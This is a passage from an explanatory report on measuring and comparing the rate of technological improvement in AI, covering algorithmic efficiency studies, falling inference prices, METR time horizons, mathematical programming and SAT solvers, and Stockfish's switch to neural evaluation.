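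Patents that merely apply AI also complicate the estimates. A patent on a medical scanner that uses a neural network to find tumours cites earlier scanners as well as earlier neural networks, and its centrality comes from both. Rezazadegan and colleagues mention this as a caveat for all their estimates. It particularly affects language generation, because patents on chatbots and voice assistants are likely to cite patents on computer networks and messaging. Singh and colleagues found the highest improvement rates in those technologies, so some of the 1.96 estimated for language generation may reflect progress in internet technology.

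### Preprints and other remedies

The study's main proposal for future work is to include research papers. AI researchers usually post their results as preprints, free online versions that appear before peer review. Preprints cite one another, so their centrality can be calculated the same way as for patents. Hummon and Doreian developed the path count for research papers in 1989, to trace the sequence that led to the discovery of the structure of DNA. Including preprints would also cover open research and remove most of the delay.

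Rezazadegan and colleagues considered using papers for the 2024 study but rejected them. Patent applicants have a legal duty to cite the earlier inventions they know of, whereas researchers cite more loosely, often cite themselves, and sometimes cite work they haven't used. A network of preprints would have these faults and would also need a new formula, because the existing coefficients translate the centrality of patents into k and there is no reason to expect them to work for papers. Fitting new coefficients requires fields with both a large preprint literature and a long performance record. Most of the thirty training domains, which include milling machines and incandescent lamps, would be of little use.

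*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measures citations within and between five subfields from 2000 to 2024. It divides the number observed by the number expected by chance, so a ratio of 1 means no special connection. Between different subfields, only the ratio from computer vision to machine learning exceeds 1, at 1.1. Computer vision also became more self-contained, with its internal citation ratio rising from 4.1 to 6.2, while most of the other subfields became less so. This fits the low patent-based rate for computer vision if fast improvement depends on absorbing ideas from elsewhere. The paper does not convert its citation ratios into improvement rates.

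Rezazadegan and colleagues also suggest weighting each patent by how much of it is about AI, which would reduce the influence of patents on scanners and chatbots. They also suggest accounting for time in the regression, which currently averages patents from different decades without considering how the network has changed. Both changes would probably improve the estimates, but neither would show whether the estimates are right. To check that, they point out, researchers could measure improvement rates directly from existing performance data for some AI models, including their accuracy and power consumption.

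## Rates measured directly on AI systems

Researchers have measured the progress of AI systems without using patents, but they had to work around the lack of an agreed performance metric. Most fix a level of performance and track how much computation or money is needed to reach it. Others track the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. When researchers track computation or money, q is one divided by the amount needed, so k is 0.69 if that amount halves every year. The published figures, converted in this way, give values of k from under 0.5 to nearly 7.

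### Retraining old networks

The most direct approach is to train networks from different years to the same standard and count the computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the standard of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. For 79.1% of the photographs in the ImageNet collection, the correct label was among AlexNet's five best guesses. They trained later networks from scratch until each first matched this score, and calculated

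computation = operations per image × images per pass × passes through the data

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, so faster chips don't affect the result. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half as many operations. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which gives a k of 0.52.

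Small decisions affect this figure. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its makers had stopped training then, the gain would have been 30 times and k would have been 0.47. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, which often raised their measured gains by a factor of two to four. Over seven years, each factor of two changes k by 0.1.

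The rate also varies with the task, though at a higher standard of image recognition the halving time was almost the same, at 17 months. In machine translation, the computation needed fell 61-fold in three years, a k of about 1.4. For a system that plays the video game Dota 2, it fell fivefold in two months, which would be a k of about 10. But the Dota 2 figure compares one team's first attempt with its second, and Hernandez and Brown say such cases belong to a different regime from the work of a whole research community.

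The method can't count progress made before someone first reaches the standard. Older techniques might have needed an impossible amount of computation to match AlexNet, so AlexNet itself may have been a larger advance than all the progress of the following seven years. Hernandez and Brown therefore think their figure is probably too low.

### Fitting a curve to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate for language models from about 231 published results from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow:

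loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to fit. Better algorithms enter the formula as if N and D grew by themselves, at the rates k_N and k_D. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the rate of algorithmic progress:

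k = k_N + k_D

In the preferred version of the formula, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so k is 0.99. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a k of 0.58 to 1.85. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula hardly changed the central estimate but widened the interval for k to between 0.47 and 5.5.

The interval is wide largely because algorithms improved while budgets grew, so it is hard to tell which reduced the loss. The estimate also depends on the method. Ho and colleagues report that an earlier study used the same kind of fit for image recognition and found a halving time of nine months, compared with 16 months from retraining.

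The formula also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests that most of the measured progress may be due to better data. If so, "algorithmic progress" would be the wrong name for it, though the savings in computation would be just as real.

### Faster estimates from recent models

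Loss on a fixed text is a narrow measure, and most tests of broader ability last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by joining many tests together. It gives each model a single capability C and each benchmark, or standard test, a single difficulty D, and assumes that

share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

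where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it gets half the answers right. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

To separate algorithms from computation, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same algorithms and data, so the differences in capability between them show what extra computation achieves. On average, C rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(computation). Among the best models of each date, C would have risen by 0.297 a year even with constant computation. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have had to increase it at a rate of

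k = 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77

which is about six times a year.

The 0.168 is the weak point, because it comes from three families of four models each and everything else is divided by it. The estimated yearly gain is five times using the first Llama family, four times using the second, and 20 times using Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year, or a k of 0 to 3.9, so the data are compatible with no algorithmic progress.

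*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed for a capability that some model has already reached. The median trend in the analysis is a 16-fold reduction per year (a k of 2.8). The author's central forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, well below the 60-fold in the title, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold (a k of 0.7 to 5.3).

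These estimates are probably too high as measures of algorithmic progress alone. Developers may have trained recent models more intensively on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Many recent models are also reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. This takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, which is not included in measures of training computation.

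### Savings that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that an algorithmic improvement reduces computation by the same factor in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations reduced the computation needed by less than half. Together, the innovations reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before the transformer. Multiplying their individual effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

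They then trained models of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Dividing the budget better between model size and training text also saves more computation in large models than in small ones.

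In total, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a k of 0.74. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the better division of the budget, the two changes whose benefits grow with scale. A small training run of 10^16 operations may have gained only about 20-fold over the same years, a k of 0.27. The same inventions therefore give very different rates depending on the size of the training run.

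The rate also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers stopped inventing things and only trained ever larger models of one modern type, the efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM would still grow by 63% a year (k = 0.49), because LSTMs fall further behind as budgets grow. The modern type is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so k is 0 for that comparison.

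The apparent progress in the LSTM comparison comes entirely from spending. Training budgets have grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, a rate of 1.41. If the advantage over an LSTM grows as computation to the power 0.35, then

k = 0.35 × 1.41 = 0.49

Measuring algorithmic progress was supposed to remove the effect of growing computing power, and for improvements of this kind it doesn't.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and because researchers have spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. But the experiments show the gap widening without any extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had already warned that their rate does not account for this effect, and that they never observed an efficiency gain as large as the 22,000-fold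 one it implies for 2014 to 2023.

### The price of a fixed capability

Another option is to track the price of a given quality of answer, since most people pay to use a model rather than to train one. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks over three years, using prices per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The price of matching OpenAI's GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, a k of 3.7. Across the performance levels studied, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, or a k of 2.2 to 6.8. The fastest falls all occurred in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI cautions that they may not persist.

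Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. They calculated the cost of completing the whole benchmark by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. This matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. If the price per token falls fortyfold while answers become four times as long, the price of an answer falls only tenfold. Their data also start later, in April 2024, and include many more models.

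They fitted the line

ln(cost) = constant + b × ln(right answers / wrong answers) + c × date

in which k is −c. They left out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score, much as the older studies of batteries and chips kept only records.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | k | 90% interval for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 times | 1.67 | 0.90 to 2.45 |
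| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 2.46 | 1.66 to 3.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 1.54 | −0.39 to 3.47 |

The interval for software repairs includes zero, so those 13 data points are consistent with no fall in cost at all.

A price can fall because algorithms improve, chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On the science questions, the cost of using open models fell at a rate of 1.53. Cheaper hardware accounts for 0.36 of this, which leaves 1.17 for algorithms, or about a threefold improvement a year. They attribute the 0.14 difference between the open-model rate and the overall rate of 1.67 to competition.

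For mathematics, the same calculation gives almost the same rate for algorithms (1.19) but a different rate for competition (0.91). The competition estimate looks unreliable, because the same companies sell the same models for both benchmarks and competition should have affected both about equally.

The estimate for algorithms also depends on leaving out uncompetitive models. If all open models are included, the cost of answering the science questions fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Cheaper hardware alone would have reduced the cost by more than that, so this figure would mean that algorithms had become worse. Using only the best models is reasonable for a rate meant to describe the best available technology, but the result is a poor guide to the typical model.

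The rate depends even more on the level of performance. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores on the science questions, and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest. Newly reached levels seem to start out very expensive and get cheap quickly, so studies of recent achievements will find a much higher k than studies of old ones.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks prices by market segment. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, which gives k values of 0.63 and 0.45. Flagship prices showed no clear trend. These rates are lower than those for a fixed capability, probably in part because the models in each segment keep improving, as mid-range laptops do.

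The cost of running the best available model has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They also measured how fast scores improve at constant cost. On the science questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers grew at a rate of 1.30 a year among the competitive models, but at only 0.68 when cost was held constant, so about half of the progress came with higher spending per answer. In mathematics the two rates were much closer, at 2.6 overall and 2.2 at constant cost.

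### The length of tasks

The time horizon measures rising performance rather than falling cost. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled professionals carry out a set of software and research tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve for each system, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of one hour and a b of 1 succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. The improvement rate k is the slope of a straight line fitted to ln h against the release dates of the leading systems.

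*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes METR's updated figures. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. This gives a k of 1.29, with an interval of 1.14 to 1.56. The doubling has been faster since 2023. The 80% horizon has the same doubling time, as the curve predicts if b is similar for all systems. If b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same rate.

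This interval is much narrower than those for algorithmic progress, partly because METR doesn't try to separate the causes. The horizon grows when developers find better algorithms, buy better chips or spend more on training. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth (range 31 to 71%), which would be about 0.59 of the 1.29.

The horizon has a natural zero and a familiar unit, unlike many AI metrics, so k is well defined. But doubling the horizon needn't double anything that users care about. Tadepalli converts horizons into the share of AI research work that systems can do, assuming that METR's tasks are representative of that work and that the lengths of long tasks follow a power law. Each doubling of the horizon then removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. If progress is measured by the reciprocal of the remaining share, it grows as the horizon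 to the power of 1.31, and k rises from 1.29 to 1.69. The exponent could be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.87, which gives a converted rate between 0.67 and 2.41.

### An index with several rates

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the capability score C on a different numerical scale. On C's original scale, the best models have gained about 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

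k can't be calculated from a steady gain in points alone, because the scale's zero and the size of a point are both conventions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets them by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, at 0 and its a at 1.

Anyone who wants a k has to choose what a point stands for, and there are at least three reasonable choices:

| What the index stands for | Calculation | k |
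|---|---|---|
| Ratio of right to wrong answers on WinoGrande | 1 × 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Time horizon | 3.69 × 0.55 | 2.03 |
| Computation needed without better algorithms | 0.55 / 0.168 | 3.27 |

The 3.69 comes from comparing capability scores with METR's time horizons, which match fairly well (R² = 0.85). The third row adds the contributions of algorithms and computation. Subtracting the 1.77 for algorithms leaves 1.50 for computation, which means computation grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, close to the growth in training budgets that other researchers have measured. All three conversions are reasonable, but the highest rate is six times the lowest, even though they describe the same straight line on the same chart.

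### The rates side by side

| Measure | Source | Period | Halving or doubling time | k | Uncertainty in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, image recognition | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 0.52 | no interval given |
| Training computation, language | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 0.99 | 0.58 to 1.85 |
| Training computation, language, reconstructed from experiments | Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 11 months | 0.74 | about 0.27 for small models |
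| Training computation, many benchmarks | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | to 2025 | 4.7 months | 1.77 | 0 to 3.9 |
| Training computation, catch-up | MIRI | recent models | 2.9 months | 2.8 | 0.7 to 5.3 (forecast) |
| Price per token, GPT-4 level in science | Epoch AI | three years | 2.3 months | 3.7 | 2.2 to 6.8 across levels |
| Cost of a benchmark, science | Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 5 months | 1.67 | 0.90 to 2.45 |
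| The same, open models, without hardware gains | Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 7 months | 1.17 | 0.43 to 1.91 |
| 50% time horizon | METR, quoted by Tadepalli | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.29 | 1.14 to 1.56 |
| Capability index | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | to 2025 | none | undefined | gains 0.45 to 0.67 points a year |

The rates differ partly because the measures include different sources of improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year, investment in computing by 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency by 3 times. The corresponding rates are 0.41, 0.92 and 1.10, which add up to 2.42. Algorithmic progress is meant to include only algorithmic efficiency. The price of a fixed capability also reflects cheaper hardware, and the time horizon reflects all three.

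Dollar costs can also fall for reasons that have little to do with technology. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest to train an image-recognition network as cheaply as possible. The cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 within a year, while the computation needed to meet the same standard fell only tenfold in about four years. Much of the difference came from cheaper cloud computing and better use of existing chips.

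The measured rate also depends on whether the standard stays fixed. A fixed standard gets easier to reach as knowledge spreads and developers train small, cheap models to imitate larger ones. Neither helps whoever reaches a new standard first, so prices for a given capability could fall by five to ten times a year while the best model became more expensive to run.

Similar rates don't necessarily confirm each other either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists halving times of 8 months for training computation between 2012 and 2023, 6 months in a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 7½ months for the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025. Training and running costs could well fall at different rates, so the match may be a coincidence.

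The disagreement matters for forecasts. Tadepalli models whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress indefinitely. One of his two conditions for this is that algorithmic efficiency grows faster than research effort, which he estimates grows at 0.86 a year. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92, just above that threshold, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. Knowing the efficiency growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the model's answer, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

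Some of these rates aren't comparable with those for batteries or solar panels. Spending twice as much on solar panels buys twice the power, but doubling the training computation doesn't make a model twice as good. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that a transformer's excess loss, the part above the minimum that no model can avoid, is proportional to computation to the power −0.093. An algorithmic k of 0.99 would therefore reduce excess loss at a rate of only about 0.09 a year, roughly the rate at which solar panels improve.

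The cost of running a model is a better match. Twice the money buys twice as many answers of the same quality, so answers per dollar is the same kind of ratio as watts per dollar. Measured in answers per dollar, AI improved at a rate of 1.67 in science and 2.46 in mathematics, far above the 0.651 of optical telecommunication, the fastest of the thirty domains with measured rates. But the AI rates come from 19 months of prices, compared with 14 years of data for optical telecommunication.

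## Comparing AI methods on the same task

Nearly all the improvement rates measured on AI systems come from comparing neural networks with older neural networks, so they can't show whether deep learning improves more slowly than other methods. Rezazadegan and colleagues' patent-based ranking puts rule-based machine learning ahead of deep learning, and testing that requires measuring both methods on the same task.

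### What a fair comparison requires

An analyst comparing the improvement rates of two AI methods has to measure both on the same task, with the same metric and over the same period. The period matters because a method's rate can change a great deal from one decade to the next. The analyst also has to separate gains in the method from gains due to faster hardware, because a program that runs faster only on a newer computer has not itself improved.

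The metric is the hardest of these to agree on. Suppose an insurer has two systems for sorting claims, one that learns rules and one that uses a neural network, with these invented figures:

| | Errors, 2020 | Errors, 2024 | Cost per 1,000 claims, 2020 | Cost per 1,000 claims, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 8% | 2% | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Neural network | 4% | 2% | $16.00 | $1.00 |

The rules improve faster than the network when measured by 1/error (0.35 a year against 0.17), but more slowly when measured by claims per dollar (0.17 a year against 0.69). If the two measures are combined, the ranking depends on the weights chosen. In this example, the rules rank higher only for an insurer who values halving the errors more than an eightfold cut in price.

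### Solvers for planning problems

Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities under simple proportional constraints, such as the cheapest production plan for a factory with limited labour and materials. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of aeroplanes an airline schedules. This makes the problems much harder. The programs that solve both kinds of problem search and calculate by explicit rules and don't need to learn from data.

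Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same computer. For each problem they took the fastest solver of each generation, which suits a rate meant to describe the best available performance. They measured the contribution of hardware separately, by running an unchanged old solver on an old Pentium III and on the new machine. Dividing the logarithms of their results by 20 years gives these rates:

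| Source of improvement | Speed-up | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better linear programming solvers | 9 times | 0.11 | 6.3 years |
| Better mixed-integer solvers | 50 times | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| Faster hardware | 20 times | 0.15 | 4.6 years |

Speed-ups from hardware and software multiply together, so their annual improvement rates can be added. Mixed-integer programming improved at a total rate of 0.35 a year, the same as Moore's revised forecast for chips. More than half of the improvement came from better software.

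The comparison does not perfectly separate software from hardware. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one, so some of the improvement attributed to software depended on the hardware.

Unsolved problems are harder to account for. The 50-fold speed-up covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. In the newest of the three problem collections, 149 of 240 problems could not be solved by any old solver within a day, while the new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Solvers improved most on these problems, but the 50-fold figure leaves them out. An analyst can include them by assuming that the old solvers finished at the time limit, or at some multiple of it. Koch and colleagues show that this gives a speed-up of 37 to 8,125 times, depending on the limit and the multiple,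 which is a k of 0.18 to 0.45. They prefer to report the 50-fold speed-up and the number of newly solvable problems separately. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers on these same collections, which biases the measured speed-up upward.

The rate also depends on the period. Koch and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of CPLEX, one of the commercial solvers, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, quotes a much higher cumulative estimate. All the figures below are for mixed-integer programming and exclude hardware gains:

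| Comparison | Period | Speed-up | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1991–2007 | 68 times | 0.26 |
| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12 times | 0.50 |
| CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7 times | 0.15 |
| Best solvers of each date | 2001–2020 | 50 times | 0.20 |
| Cumulative estimate | 1991–2015 | 780,000 times | 0.57 |

The first and last rows start in the same year, but their values of k differ by a factor of two. Time limits probably explain part of this difference, because a solver that runs out of time looks faster than it is. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of the problems in its comparison within the 30,000-second limit.

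Progress in linear programming slowed down even more. Robert Bixby, a co-founder of CPLEX and later of its rival Gurobi, credited better algorithms with a thousandfold speed-up between 1987 and 2001, a k of about 0.5. Gurobi acknowledged in a 2017 presentation that these algorithms had improved little since 2004. Solver makers have an incentive to report fast progress, as Hernandez and Brown point out about a 21-year series from Gurobi's chief executive, so this admission is more credible than most of their claims. Progress has not stopped, though. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use graphics processors effectively for linear programs, which none of the leading solvers did in 2020.

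### Old solvers on a new computer

SAT solvers are programs that check whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) asked whether twenty years of better software had achieved more than twenty years of better hardware. They ran new solvers on a computer from 1999 and old solvers on one from 2019, and gave each solver 15 minutes per problem. The old solvers were hard to run because some source code had been lost and one well-known solver wouldn't start on any recent version of Linux.

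| Average number solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers succeeds, the two combinations tie at 124 problems each.

These counts don't give a k directly, because they can't exceed 200 and solving one more problem doesn't always mean the same gain in speed. But the tie allows a rough estimate. If better software and better hardware let people solve the same number of problems in the same time, they gave about the same speed-up. Koch and colleagues' tests suggest the hardware speed-up was about 20 times, although they used somewhat different machines. The two groups of solvers are about 18 years apart on average, so k for the software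 is ln(20)/18, or roughly 0.17, which is close to the rate for mixed-integer programming.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to separate methods from hardware. Of the new solvers, MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the 2019 computer (195), followed by CaDiCal (190) and Glucose (188). On the 1999 computer the order was reversed, with Glucose solving 106, CaDiCal 98 and MapleSat19 77. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned MapleSat19 closely to modern machines. Among the old solvers, Grasp gained almost nothing from the newer computer, going from 73 problems to 76, while siege went from 37 to 93.

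Fichte and colleagues also tested the computer scientist Donald Knuth's uniform versions of two generations of SAT methods. The older method tries values and backtracks when it hits a contradiction. The newer one also learns from each contradiction, so as not to repeat it. On the old computer, the newer method solved 31 problems and the older one solved 6. On the new computer, they solved 98 and 4, so the newer method seemed to benefit more from faster hardware. But when both methods first simplified the formula, the older one gained proportionally more from the new computer. It went from 4 problems to 45, about eleven times as many, while the newer method went from 31 to 104, a little over three times as many. A comparison on a single machine can therefore be misleading, and it is safest to test both methods on several.

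Whether to count hardware gains matters a great deal for deep learning, which depends on graphics processors that barely existed in 1999. A user deciding which method will serve best should include the hardware gains each method can exploit, while a researcher comparing how fast the methods' ideas are advancing should exclude them as far as possible.

### Chess before and after neural evaluation

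Chess comes closest to a direct comparison between a neural and a non-neural method. A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. In Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, experts wrote the scoring rules by hand until 2020. That year the project kept its conventional search but introduced NNUE, a small neural network that learns to score positions from millions of examples and runs quickly on ordinary processors.

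Players and engines are rated in Elo points, a scale on which the expected score depends only on the difference d between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. Like AI capability indices, the scale has no natural zero. The Stockfish team says its engine gained about 80 points a year between version 7 (2016) and version 14 (2021), which in terms of odds is a k of 0.46. This figure depends on the test conditions. The team gives the total gain as at least 400 points, while *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish wiki, lists gains of 512 to 611 points, depending on the set of opening positions.

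The gain from the network itself varied even more. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 points in the first tests. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, on Chess.com, describes a 600-game tournament in which the old and new versions were almost indistinguishable. The wiki lists version 12, the first with a network, as 174 to 217 points stronger than version 11. The wiki's games lasted only seconds, and rating differences tend to be larger in fast games because fewer end in draws.

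Thinking time is a better basis for k than Elo, because it has a natural zero and allows comparison with the solvers. The question becomes how much less time a new version needs to play as well as an old one on the same computer. The wiki's tests show that 20% more time was worth about 39 points to the versions with hand-written evaluation. One unit of ln(time) was therefore worth about 39 / ln(1.2), or 214 points. Version 11 was 231 points stronger than version 7, which corresponds to about 2.9 times as much thinking time. Over the four years between the two releases, that gives a k of 0.27. The same calculation for the early neural versions, and the wiki's direct tests of later ones, give:

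| Versions | Period | Evaluation | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 | 2016–2020 | hand-written | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| 12 to 15 | 2020–2022 | neural | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| 14 to 17, short games | 2021–2024 | neural | about 0.56 |
| 14 to 17, longer games | 2021–2024 | neural | at least 0.65 |

The ranges in the first two rows come from three sets of openings. For the third row, the Stockfish team reports that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. In longer games, version 17 was still ahead when version 14 had eight times as much time, the largest time advantage in the wiki's data. The wiki gives the break-even point as 16 times, which would mean a k of 0.87, but this figure is apparently an extrapolation.

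Stockfish improved two to three times as fast with neural evaluation as it had before. This is decent evidence that neural networks raised the rate of improvement as well as the level of performance, since the task, the metric and the hardware were the same. But the two rates come from different periods, and a new technique often yields its easiest gains first. Developers also improved the search in both periods. The measure also leaves out the computation used in training. The network in version 14 was trained partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a much larger neural network, so some of the reduction in thinking time required a great deal of computation beforehand.

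The choice of metric matters here as well. On one model of processor, Stockfish examined 2.3 million positions per second just before the switch and about 1.3 million in 2023, so the engine would have seemed to be getting worse if judged by that metric.

### Can learned rules still overtake neural networks?

A method can be far behind and still be improving faster. If both rates stay constant, the crossover formula gives the time it needs to overtake: the logarithm of the performance ratio divided by the difference in k. Rezazadegan and colleagues estimate k at 0.92 for rule-based machine learning. They print no figure for deep learning, but 0.5 is a plausible value. If the rules start out 100 times behind, they need

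t = ln(100) / (0.92 − 0.5) = 4.6 / 0.42 ≈ 11 years

Counting from 2020, when the patent data ends, the rules would take the lead in about 2031. If they started 1,000 times behind, they would take the lead in 2036 or 2037. Deep learning's dominance in 2026 is therefore consistent with the ranking.

The ranking implies that the gap is closing. At these rates, a 100-fold gap in 2020 would have shrunk to about eightfold by 2026. On tasks where the two methods performed equally well in 2020, rules would now be about 12 times better. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite the view that deep learning has an advantage only on raw data such as images. On that view, rules should have started close to level on other tasks, such as making predictions from tables of customer records. A twelvefold lead on such tasks would be hard to overlook, so the lack of any well-known example counts somewhat against the ranking.

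A proper test would compare the improvement rates directly. Researchers could run rule learners and neural networks from 2020 and 2026 on the same prediction problems and the same computers, and record their error and cost. This would be much easier than getting software from 1996 to run again. But nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or any performance series since 2020 for rule-based machine learning or logic programming.

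In the available measurements, methods related to logic programming and learned rules improved more slowly than deep learning. Of the methods measured, SAT solvers are the closest to logic programming, since some modern logic programming systems use the same kind of search. Mixed-integer solvers are relevant to learned rules because they can find the most accurate small set of rules. Excluding hardware gains, these solvers improved at 0.2 a year or less after 2001. Stockfish improved at 0.27 a year with hand-written chess evaluation, which is also a set of rules, though not learned ones. For deep learning, with hardware excluded, the computation needed to train a network fell at 0.52 a year for image recognition and 0.99 for language models, and neural chess engines improved at 0.56 or more.

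The contrast may be partly due to the age of the methods. SAT and mixed-integer solvers were mature by 2001, and mixed-integer programming improved at 0.5 a year in the late 1990s, as fast as image recognition did later. The comparison also uses different metrics, training costs and solving times. None of these programs does quite what the patents on rule-based machine learning describe, finding many local rules in a body of data.

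Given the formula's usual error, estimates of 0.92 and 0.5 give odds of about three to one that rule-based methods are improving faster. Those odds assume that the formula works for AI, but it is least reliable for fast-moving technologies. The measured rates also have faults, but they describe what programs can do and are consistently higher for neural networks. Deep learning therefore seems more likely to have been improving faster than rule-based methods, at least on the tasks where people use it most.

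### Systems that combine methods

Many leading systems combine methods. The chess engine Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and its team credits both a redesigned neural network, which detects threatened pieces more directly, and a refined search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps in a mathematical proof, and a conventional program checks every step against the rules of logic. A patent on a system like AlphaProof could count towards deep learning, logic programming or both.

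The improvement of a combined system is hard to split into a rate for each part, because the parts affect one another and their contributions don't add up to the total. Koch and colleagues encountered this with mixed-integer solvers, where one technique often makes another more effective. Sometimes the remaining components make up for part of the loss when developers switch one off.

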